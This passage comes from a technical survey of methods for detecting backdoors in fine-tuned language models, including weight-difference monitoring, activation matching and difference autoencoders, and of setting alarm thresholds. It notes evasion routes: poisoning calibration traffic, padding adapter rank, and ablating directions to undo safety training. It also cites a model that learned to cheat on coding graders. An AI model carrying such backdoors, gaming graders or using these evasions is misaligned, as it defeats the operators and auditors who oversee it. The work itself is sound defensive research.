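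More recent work suggests that words related to a backdoor can be read from the weights in other ways. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the weight difference into vocabulary tokens using the base model's "lens", a tool that expresses a model's internal vectors as words. In 11 of 12 settings, a token that named the backdoor was among the first ten. They scored methods based on weights, hidden states and outputs on the same scale, and this weight-based method was the strongest overall, though not against every attacker. Some changes to the training hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the others.

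## Finding the prompts on which the two models diverge

Averaging over prompts can hide a backdoor. If the hidden states of the suspect and base models differ 50 times as much on one triggered prompt as on each of 999 others, that prompt raises the average by only about 5%, and two clean fine-tunes could easily differ by that much. If the defender scores each prompt separately, the triggered one scores far higher than the rest.

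An auditor can use such scores before release by running a large set of prompts through the models and reading the highest-scoring prompts. An operator can score requests as users send them to the deployed model. The operator has an advantage because an attacker must send the trigger to use the backdoor, while the auditor's prompt set may not include the trigger or anything similar enough to raise the score.

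### Watching the strongest directions of the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method for the operator called WeightWatch. It starts from the weight difference ΔW. If a matrix receives the vector a, fine-tuning has changed its output by

ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i,

where σ_i are the singular values, v_i the matching input directions and u_i the output directions. A strong direction has a large σ_i. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, v_i · a should be large for one of the strong directions when the trigger is present and small when it is absent. The hidden state then moves along u_i only on triggered prompts.

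In every layer except the last three, WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices that add the results of the attention and MLP blocks to the hidden state. This gives 1,160 directions for a model with 32 layers. The operator runs ordinary conversations through the suspect model, and WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the hidden state of any token, keeping separate ranges for prompts and answers. On live traffic, it flags a conversation if any token falls outside a range by more than 0.01. The operator needs the base model only to compute the directions, and so doesn't have to run two models on every request.

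Suppose one direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with the hidden states of tokens in ordinary conversations ranged from −0.25 to 0.40. A token with the hidden state (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) has a cosine of 0.2/1.14, or 0.18, and passes. A token with the hidden state (0.2, 1.6, 0.3) has a cosine of 1.2/1.64, or 0.73, and WeightWatch flags the conversation. It also widens the range to include 0.73, so the same prompt would pass the next time. The operator therefore has to investigate the first flag. For the same reason, a trigger that appears in the calibration conversations may never be flagged, and an attacker who can send requests during calibration could use it once to make later uses look normal.

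Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a limit on false positives. After n − 1 calibration conversations, a new one from the same source has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations this is about 5%, or 10% when prompts and answers have separate ranges. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because the 0.01 margin allows small excesses. The limit holds only while live traffic resembles the calibration conversations.

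### Which backdoors WeightWatch caught

The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations from two public chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat, and set aside a tenth of them to measure false positives. They counted how many triggered requests WeightWatch flagged before the model began its response, when an operator could still block the response, and how many it had flagged by the end of the response.

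| Training method and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
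| Full fine-tuning, two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, one string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67% for the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. They suspect that the ranges already covered "2024" and "OpenAI", since both are common in the calibration conversations. But when they trained a replacement with three invented words, WeightWatch flagged only 53% of triggered requests before the answer and 70% by the end, so common words can explain only a small part of the low detection rate. The misses for the full fine-tunes with alternative triggers all came from checkpoints saved in the first 200 training steps, when the backdoor was not yet fully established. That took until around step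 250.

An earlier version of the paper reported lower detection rates, from 56% to 100%, at about 1% false positives. The 56% was for fully fine-tuned models whose backdoor needed two trigger words together. Zhong and Raghunathan had trained those models on a small, inconsistent public dataset, and the models often wrote incoherently. With better training data, the detection rate for the same kind of backdoor was 100%. This suggests that a carelessly made backdoor can be harder to detect this way, although the model's incoherent answers might reveal it.

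The full fine-tunes were also favourable to the method because at least half of their 1,252 training examples contained a trigger word. A backdoor that common in the training data is likely to dominate the strongest directions. If the trigger appeared in 1% of a large dataset, its direction might rank below the top 20 in every matrix, in which case WeightWatch would not monitor it. The paper does not test how detection changes with the share of poisoned examples.

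Detection was less consistent when the behaviour concerned a whole subject. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch with questions about subjects that three models had been trained to "unlearn". It flagged 91% of the questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

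An operator can also remove a flagged direction from the hidden state and let the model continue, instead of blocking the request. In the model trained to block harmful content, removing such directions and starting the answer with a compliant sentence raised the success rate of harmful requests to 82%, compared with at most 9.6% for three other attacks. The directions therefore affect behaviour, and removing them automatically can undo a safety measure as easily as a backdoor.

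### BEAT and plain subtraction

BEAT, a rival detector, needs no access to the model's internals. It combines the incoming text with a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and flags the text if the model no longer refuses. Zhong and Raghunathan compared BEAT with WeightWatch on the five models trained with poisoned feedback. They also tried the plain length of Δh.

| Model | WeightWatch, under 2% false positives | Length of Δh, 2% | BEAT, 2% | BEAT, 10% |
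|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| Trojan 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Trojan 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| Trojan 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

BEAT's results depend heavily on what counts as ordinary traffic. Its developers measured false positives on 100 short UltraChat prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used longer and more varied conversations, some with jailbreak attempts. Even a harmless instruction to summarise "the passage above" can cause a false positive, because the model summarises the harmful request instead of refusing it. Zhong and Raghunathan's comparison doesn't show that BEAT fails on the traffic its developers had in mind, but their conversations are closer to what an operator would receive.

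The length of Δh failed for a different reason. On Trojan 3, it flagged 11.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 71.6% of harmful requests without it. The same training run had taught the model both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and the refusals changed the hidden states more than the trigger did. WeightWatch measures each direction separately, so a large change along one doesn't hide an unusual value along another.

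Subtracting the base model's weights was essential for some models. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the strongest directions from the suspect model's weights alone, WeightWatch still caught every attack on Trojans 2 and 5. On Trojan 1, it caught 7% of attacks at a false positive rate of almost 10%, which is worse than flagging conversations at random.

An auditor can also look up the conversations that produced the highest and lowest cosine for each of the same directions. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations for the public models OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had another model summarise ten conversations from each extreme. Several of the summaries for Qwen mentioned emojis. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

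Summaries can also omit important content. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese political ideology, but the short summary mentioned only sentences that broke off midway. A summary could omit a rare trigger in the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor if no conversation in the collection contains its trigger.

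### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to find a backdoor from prompts that only resemble its trigger. They take a clean model, ideally the suspect's base model, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. The training minimises

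loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖² / ‖h_suspect(x)‖², summed over layers.

The division stops the later layers, which have the longest hidden states, from dominating the loss. The training uses no labels or written answers. Afterwards, the auditor scores each test prompt by how far the copy still differs from the suspect at the prompt's last token:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))], summed over layers.

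Because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's usual behaviour but not its backdoor. As a rough illustration, suppose that fine-tuning made every answer more formal, which adds 5 to the length of Δh on every prompt, and planted a backdoor, which adds 2 on triggered prompts. Comparing the suspect with the base model gives lengths of 5 on ordinary prompts and 7 on triggered ones, so a triggered prompt scores 1.4 times as high. If the copy learns enough of the formality to reduce the 5 to 0.1, comparing the suspect with the copy gives 0.1 and 2.1, so a triggered prompt scores 21 times as high. CANARY's filter is also meant to remove harmless change, but it requires identifying features of writing style first.

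The two models can also diverge on prompts close to the trigger. One of the test models answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. It therefore has to check any prompt about Harry Potter or obsessive fans for the trigger, even when it then answers normally. The copy's training did little to teach it this check, so its hidden states differ from the suspect's on these prompts.

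### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, covering subjects that ordinary users might raise. A language model wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter model, the average cosine distance was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't trigger the backdoor, ranked first, averaging about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the mean. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise, which don't trigger it either, also scored high, though the paper variously gives their score as 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 standard deviations.

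The researchers tested eight backdoored models, including four they had trained themselves. The table gives scores in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. The last column uses normalised discounted cumulative gain to measure how well the top ten groups match the backdoor. When only one group is relevant, this measure is 1 if that group ranks first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. A random order averages 0.01 to 0.02.

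| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Top-ten ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| An openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| A user in severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| A fixed deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
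| An arbitrary string (Trojan 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| An arbitrary string (Trojan 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

The large numbers for triggered prompts are mostly useful to an operator. An auditor doesn't have those prompts, so the ranking matters more. The federal-employee backdoor needs two conditions at once, and the ranking revealed each one separately. Questions about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above the mean. In the model with the deployment marker, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest without triggering the backdoor.

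Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether some groups score highly for every suspect model. They looked at where the groups relevant to the other suspects' backdoors fell in each suspect's ranking. Almost none of those groups reached the top ten, except where two models shared a behaviour such as obeying harmful requests.

This check doesn't show whether a prompt stands out because of a backdoor or because the fine-tuning data covered its subject. In the four models the researchers trained, about 5% of the examples were near misses, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter with ordinary answers. Training on these alone may have made the subject stand out. The researchers raise a similar doubt about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that reveal how a program will grade the answer ranked first, but nearly all of the model's later training had involved such tasks.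 The paper doesn't test a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject without a backdoor, so it doesn't show how high the subject would rank in that case.

### Arbitrary strings and censorship

A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related subjects, so no ordinary prompt is close to it. For Trojans 3 and 5, the top groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. The auditor could infer from them that the models' handling of harmful requests had changed, but could learn nothing about the trigger string. Even that inference is uncertain, because the clean model in this test was Llama 2's official chat version, not the model the suspect models started from, and two models with separate safety training will differ on harmful requests anyway.

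The copying step seems to help when the prompt contains the trigger string. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests of these two models, the plain length of Δh rarely separated triggered prompts from the rest. After this step, triggered prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 8 and 6. The two tests used different clean models and measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

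Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. For Qwen2.5, they trained the base model to copy the official chat version, and prompts on subjects sensitive in China ranked first. A Llama 2 pair tested the same way showed no such effect. For DeepSeek, the signal was much weaker, at 0.9 standard deviations by angle and 1.8 by length, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Even the Qwen result shows only that later training changed how the model handles these subjects, not that anyone intended to install censorship.

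### A signal before the backdoor works

The score can rise before a backdoor is reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of the Harry Potter model, the related prompts entered the top 5% of groups within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still activated on many prompts that lacked the trigger. In any model, about 26 of the 518 groups fall in that top 5%. WeightWatch gave a similarly early signal on full fine-tunes with a single trigger word, flagging every triggered request at step 100.

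These results are more encouraging than the trait monitor's average lead of 0.4 training steps for emergent misalignment, but they don't give a provider the same kind of warning. WeightWatch needs a triggered request. Activation matching needs a new copy for each checkpoint, and training one takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. However, a few thousand training prompts are enough for the copy, and using up to 30,000 changed the signal little.

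A model from a different family can replace the base model, but detection is much less accurate. Haselhorst and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy two of their backdoored Qwen models, adding a layer to convert between hidden states of different sizes. Triggered prompts scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones instead of 7 to 10, and the top-ten ranking measure fell from above 0.5 to 0.13 or less. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run.

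### Autoencoders trained on the differences

A sparse autoencoder trained on Δh gives each prompt a list of feature activations instead of one score. Kumar, who trained one for the backdoor that writes vulnerable database code in 2024, minimised

loss = ‖Δh − Δĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|,

where Δĥ is the rebuilt difference, f_i are the feature activations and λ sets how strongly the training favours a short list. Kumar suggests that the backdoor adds roughly the same vector b whenever the trigger is present:

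Δh(x) ≈ t(x) b + ε(x),

where t(x) is 1 for triggered prompts and 0 for others, and ε(x) is the rest of the change. Subtraction removes most of what the two models share, so the autoencoder can spend its features on b. A crosscoder has to represent everything in both models, and the difference between them accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in the hidden states.

Kumar combined precision, recall and false positives into one score, F1 × (1 − false positive rate). The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 on four layers after full fine-tuning, and nearly the same on a LoRA version. The test's cut-off limits recall to 25%, so even a perfect feature has an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25, or 0.40, which is the highest possible score. A feature that responds to all 500 triggered prompts gets the same score as one that responds to 125. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the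 backdoor a feature captures, or whether 30,720 features work better than 3,840.

The crosscoder usually scored nearly zero, but on the last layer tested after full fine-tuning, its best feature had a precision of 62% and a score of 0.235. Part of its weakness may come from the penalty λ Σ |f_i|, which shrinks feature activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that replaces this penalty by keeping only the most active features in each batch, and Kumar expects that it might narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes existing crosscoders as too insensitive to the subtle changes that fine-tuning makes.

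In *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken*, a talk on this work, Kumar (2026) proposes running the autoencoder on a fixed set of prompts for every new version of a model, and releasing the version if the chosen feature does not activate. But Kumar needed labelled prompts to choose that feature. The autoencoder may also need triggered prompts to learn a feature for the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which sparse autoencoders detected concepts with an F1 of 0.70 when half the examples contained the concept, and 0.24 when only 1% did.

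*Believe it or Not* avoids training on triggered prompts by taking features learned from the original model and finding where they fail to reconstruct what the fine-tuned model computes. In a test on a billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them, these failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. The method resembles activation matching because both identify what a model of normal behaviour cannot reproduce.

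### What each method needs

| Method | Prompts needed in advance | Extra training | When it can reveal a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Tens of thousands of ordinary conversations without the trigger | None | Someone sends the trigger |
| Activation matching | About 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad test set | One fine-tuned copy per suspect | The test set contains the trigger or related prompts |
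| Difference autoencoder | Prompts with and without the trigger, with labels to choose a feature | One autoencoder per suspect and layer | A prompt activates the chosen feature |

WeightWatch suits an operator best because it takes little compute to run and the attacker supplies the prompt that makes the models diverge. Activation matching is the only one of the three methods that has led an auditor towards an unknown trigger without a triggered example, but it requires different prompts for training and testing. Subjects close to the trigger must be rare in the training set, or the copy will learn how the suspect model handles them. The test set must include those subjects for the auditor to see the two models diverge.

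The suspect model can supply some of the texts for the test set. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, since models sometimes reproduce their training data this way. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. When they scored all 512 with the matched copy, that question ranked second, behind the number 13427.

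## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

All of these methods produce a score, and the defender has to decide how high a score must be before a model is worth investigating. A provider screening a dataset can set a threshold from thousands of scores, but a defender checking a finished model has only one. The defender therefore has to set the threshold by scoring clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and sometimes fine-tunes they have poisoned on purpose.

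### Four threshold rules

Suppose five clean fine-tunes have scores c = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three deliberately poisoned ones have scores p = 10, 12 and 14.

| Rule | Threshold T | Models it needs | T in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean plus two deviations | T = m + 2s, where m is the mean of the clean scores and s their standard deviation | Clean | 7.2 |
| Highest clean score | T = max(c_1, …, c_n) | Clean, with no other role in the method | 6 |
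| A quarter of the gap | T = c_max + (p_min − c_max)/4 | Clean and poisoned, with no overlap in scores | 7 |
| Best difference | The T that maximises recall − false positive rate | Clean and poisoned | Anywhere between 6 and 10 |

Parekh sets CANARY's threshold at two standard deviations above the mean and puts the false positive rate below 2.5% "by construction". The rate is about 2.3% if the scores are normally distributed and the defender knows their true mean and standard deviation. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the rate can be as high as 20%. Even with normal scores, a defender who estimates the mean and standard deviation from five clean models will flag about 7% of clean models on average. These estimates also have to exclude the suspect model, because no model in a group of n can score more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the group's own mean. For five models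 that limit is 1.79, so the rule would never flag anything.

CANARY's standard deviation also describes variation between prompts, while the false positive rate depends on variation between clean models, which can be much larger.

Using the highest clean score as the threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If a new clean model comes from the same source as the n calibration models, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle sets thresholds this way from four clean adapters, which gives a 20% chance of a false alarm. Khilar does the same for whole models, but the threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B uses only one clean model, so the next clean model has a 50% chance of exceeding it.

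A defender with more clean models can choose the false positive rate. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts n clean scores and uses the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest,

where α is the false positive rate the defender will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 clean scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 96th score, or the fifth highest. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 clean scores. With fewer, *IDEA* sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

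*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how the number of clean examples affects detection by setting thresholds for a 5% false positive rate from 20, 30, 50 or 100 clean reasoning traces. Detection stayed high with a few dozen traces, and larger sets did not improve it. However, a reasoning trace is far easier to produce than a fine-tuned model, and a detector can do well with few examples only if poisoned scores are far from clean ones.

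The choice of threshold rule can matter a great deal, as Lelle's figures for the spread of update sizes show. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 poisoned adapters score above the highest clean score, 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), so a threshold set there catches them all. A threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations, about 1.065, would miss at least one. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a threshold at the highest clean score, 6.32 (in units of 10⁻⁵), catches 8 of 19 poisoned adapters. The mean plus two standard deviations is 6.55, which is above every poisoned adapter's score and would catch none.

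Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the quarter rule. They set aside a fifth of their 400 clean and 100 poisoned calibration adapters to choose the threshold, and get 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma. Setting the threshold nearer the clean scores makes it easier to catch a poisoned adapter that scores lower than those in the calibration set, at some risk of more false alarms. But the rule depends on only two adapters, the highest-scoring clean one and the lowest-scoring poisoned one, so a single odd training run can move the threshold.

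If the clean and poisoned scores overlap, they choose the threshold with the largest difference between recall and false positive rate, known as Youden's J. In the example, suppose the lowest poisoned score were 5.5 instead of 10. Flagging every score from 5.5 up would catch all three poisoned models but also flag one of the five clean ones, for a difference of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Flagging only scores above 6 would avoid the false alarm but miss one poisoned model, for a difference of 0.67, so they would choose the lower threshold. When the scores do not overlap, the difference is 1 for every threshold in the gap, so they need the quarter rule to pick one.

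Both rules require the defender to guess what an attacker would do. If the real attack is weaker than the practice attacks, its score may be lower than any in the calibration set.

### Ten poisoned models among 10,000

In a hypothetical example, a hub checks 10,000 fine-tunes, 10 of which are poisoned. We assume that clean and poisoned scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that their means are 3.28 standard deviations apart. Parekh reports this gap for CANARY at 1% poisoning, but measured it on prompts, so using it for whole models is only an illustration.

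With the threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean, 2.28% of the 9,990 clean models exceed it, which gives about 228 false alarms. The poisoned mean is 1.28 deviations above the threshold, so the hub catches 9 of the 10 poisoned models, and fewer than 4% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold to three deviations cuts the false alarms to about 13 and increases the share of real alarms to about 31%, but the hub then catches only 6 poisoned models.

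Parekh reports 100% recall at a threshold of two standard deviations, where normally distributed scores would give 90%. Either the scores were not normally distributed or there were too few of them for any misses to appear.

An alarm from the same detector is much more likely to be real when poisoning is common. If a customer has good reason to think that a tenth of a supplier's models are poisoned, they can expect 81% of alarms at the two-deviation threshold to be real.

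### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a poisoned model than to investigate a clean one. Raising the threshold from two deviations to three saves the hub about 214 investigations but misses about 2.9 more poisoned models. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss is more than about 74 times as bad as an investigation.

With normal scores, the hub can also calculate the threshold with the lowest total cost. In standard deviations above the clean mean, it is

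t = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(N_clean × C_false) / (N_poisoned × C_miss)],

where d is the gap between the means, N_clean and N_poisoned are the numbers of models, C_false is the cost of investigating a clean model, and C_miss is the cost of missing a poisoned one. Suppose an investigation costs $500 and a miss costs $50,000. The ratio in brackets is then 9.99, and t = 1.64 + 2.30/3.28 = 2.34.

| Threshold, in deviations | False alarms | Poisoned models caught | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
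|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 505 | 9.5 | 2% | $278,000 |
| 2 | 228 | 9.0 | 4% | $164,000 |
| 2.34 | 96 | 8.3 | 8% | $135,000 |
| 3 | 13 | 6.1 | 31% | $202,000 |

Maximizing Youden's J gives a threshold of 1.64, halfway between the two means, which costs twice as much as the best threshold. Youden's J weights recall and the false positive rate equally, no matter how rare poisoned models are. In this example, 1.64 would minimize cost only if a miss cost 999 times as much as an investigation.

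These costs are invented, and a real defender may struggle to estimate the cost of a miss. A backdoor in a little-used chatbot may do almost no harm, while one in an agent with access to passwords could be very expensive. A hub can sensibly use a lower threshold for such agents and spend more time checking each one.

### What a small clean test proves

The false positive rates in this calculation come from an assumed normal distribution. A defender who wants to measure the rate has to test clean models that had no part in setting the threshold. If n such models produce no false alarm, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

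1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 50 clean models triggers a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is 5.8%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no false alarms in 50 tests would be 0.942^50, or 5%. For n clean models, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The same formula applies when the threshold is set at the highest score among the n clean models, even though none of them can exceed it.

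| Clean models, no false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms that rate would cause among 9,990 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5,266 |
| 6 | 39% | 3,926 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 581 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first three rows correspond to published tests. Lelle used four clean adapters for each Qwen model and warns that the threshold describes those four rather than clean adapters in general. Khilar's test of a corrected score included six clean models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 benign adapters for each base model. Even with no false alarms in the largest of these tests, a detector could still raise hundreds at the hub.

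These one-sided limits bound the rate only from above. *IDEA* reports two-sided 95% intervals, whose upper ends would be 7.1% for 50 models and 46% for six.

The false positive rate could be no higher than about 0.09% for at least half of the hub's alarms to be real at a recall of 90%. Confirming that rate would take tests on about 3,300 clean fine-tunes without a false alarm. None of the whole-model studies discussed so far has tested anywhere near that many.

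The same arithmetic applies to recall. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught all 50 poisoned test adapters for each base model, so at 95% confidence the recall is at least 94%. That figure covers only the two triggers in the calibration set.

### Many scores from one model

A detector that examines many parts of a model has many chances to find something unusual. Haselhorst and colleagues use a top-5% cut-off, 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which selects about 26 of their 518 prompt groups in any model, clean or poisoned. An auditor can use this cut-off to decide which prompts to read first, but not to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

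The highest-scoring group is not necessarily suspicious either. If the 518 scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be more than three standard deviations above the mean about half the time. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require a threshold of about 3.7 standard deviations. In the model with the Voldemort backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six, well above that threshold. The two groups that hinted at the federal-employee backdoor scored about three, so the threshold would miss them.

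Khilar's detector takes the highest score over 49,152 tokens and ten sites, or almost half a million scores. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would be around 4.6, but clean models reached 14.7 at one site. A threshold based on a normal distribution would therefore constantly flag clean models. Khilar avoids this by computing the maximum for each clean model the same way as for the suspect. However, at a single site, the maximum differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3 between two clean models. By comparison, some backdoored Qwen models scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model.

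Repeated checks during training have the same effect. If a provider scores 20 checkpoints and each has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is 37% if the checkpoints are independent. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower. The provider can account for repeated checks by recording the highest score in each clean run and setting the threshold from those maxima.

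Using two detectors also creates more chances for false alarms. Lelle flags an adapter if either its weights or its answers to a set of probe prompts look unusual. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight test caught six poisoned adapters that the prompt test missed. But if each test has a false positive rate of 2.3%, the combined rate can be as high as 4.6%. Flagging an adapter only when it fails both tests would lower the false positive rate, but would have missed those six adapters.

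### Thresholds that failed to transfer

A threshold can also fail because the suspect model was trained differently from the clean models. Khilar at first measured false positives only on models trained with the same settings. When the test included other learning rates, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual rate and scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

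The likely cause is that the method subtracts a clean model's weights. Suppose fine-tuning at the usual learning rate moves some weight by about 8 in every clean model. Subtracting one of these models from another leaves almost nothing. Fine-tuning at a quarter of that rate might move the same weight by 2, so the subtraction leaves a difference of about 6, although the model has learned nothing unusual.

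Khilar corrected this by rescaling the weight change at each site to the typical size for clean models before subtracting:

ΔW′ = ΔW × (median size of ΔW in clean models) / (size of ΔW in the suspect).

In the example, rescaling multiplies 2 by 4, which removes the difference. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in a test of 50 suspects. This is encouraging, but the six clean models included the two that had exposed the problem, so new clean models with other learning rates would be a stronger test.

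Lelle's threshold failed when the adapter's rank changed. Lelle trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 32 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied the rank-16 threshold of 1.052 to them. The scores are again in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
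| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At every rank, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, giving an AUROC of 1.000 each time, but a perfect AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold will work elsewhere. The file that accompanies an adapter normally lists its rank, so a defender can set a separate threshold for each rank. However, an attacker could add rows and columns of zeros to a rank-8 adapter and label it rank 32. Its score would stay around 0.84, far below the rank-32 threshold. The defender could find the true rank by counting the non-zero singular values.

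Khilar's rescaling cannot solve this problem, because Lelle's score is the variation in the size of the updates, and rescaling every update to a standard size would remove that variation.

Thresholds transfer better when the score has the same scale for every model. Lelle's probe-prompt detector adds different phrases to malicious prompts and measures how often each phrase gets them past the classifier. The score is the highest success rate minus the average. A threshold of 0.025, set on the smaller Qwen model, correctly classified seven adapters for the larger Qwen model and four for Llama, although only two of the eleven were clean. But in a later experiment, Lelle expanded the set from 21 phrases to 45, and a clean adapter scored 0.031, which the same threshold would have flagged. Adding phrases makes a high maximum more likely even for a clean adapter, and with 60 malicious prompts, one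 more misclassified prompt raises a phrase's success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

A wide gap between clean and poisoned scores also helps. *HalluProbe* (2026) detects backdoors in models that process both images and text by examining what they hallucinate. With a threshold set on one attack, it was 90% to 98% accurate on six attacks. The paper also reports little change when the threshold came from a different base model, and suggests that the exact threshold hardly matters because clean and backdoored models score so differently.

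The right threshold can also depend on the prompts. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks individual requests by measuring an acceptance rate, the share of a small draft model's proposed tokens that the main model accepts. Backdoor triggers lower this rate. On clean requests, it averaged 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries, so a threshold suited to mathematics could flag many ordinary summaries. The rate still distinguished triggered requests from the summaries, with an AUROC of 0.874. When comparing hidden states, a defender can avoid this problem by using the same prompts for the suspect model and every clean fine-tune.

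### Building the clean set

All the clean fine-tunes should start from exactly the same base model as the suspect. For CANARY, two standard deviations of the clean scores is 1.2 for one base model and 1,156 for another. The spread differs between base models even for relative measures. In Khilar's clean fine-tunes, the size of the weight change ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median for SmolLM2, from 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen. A defender who had seen only SmolLM2 would expect far too little variation in the other two models.

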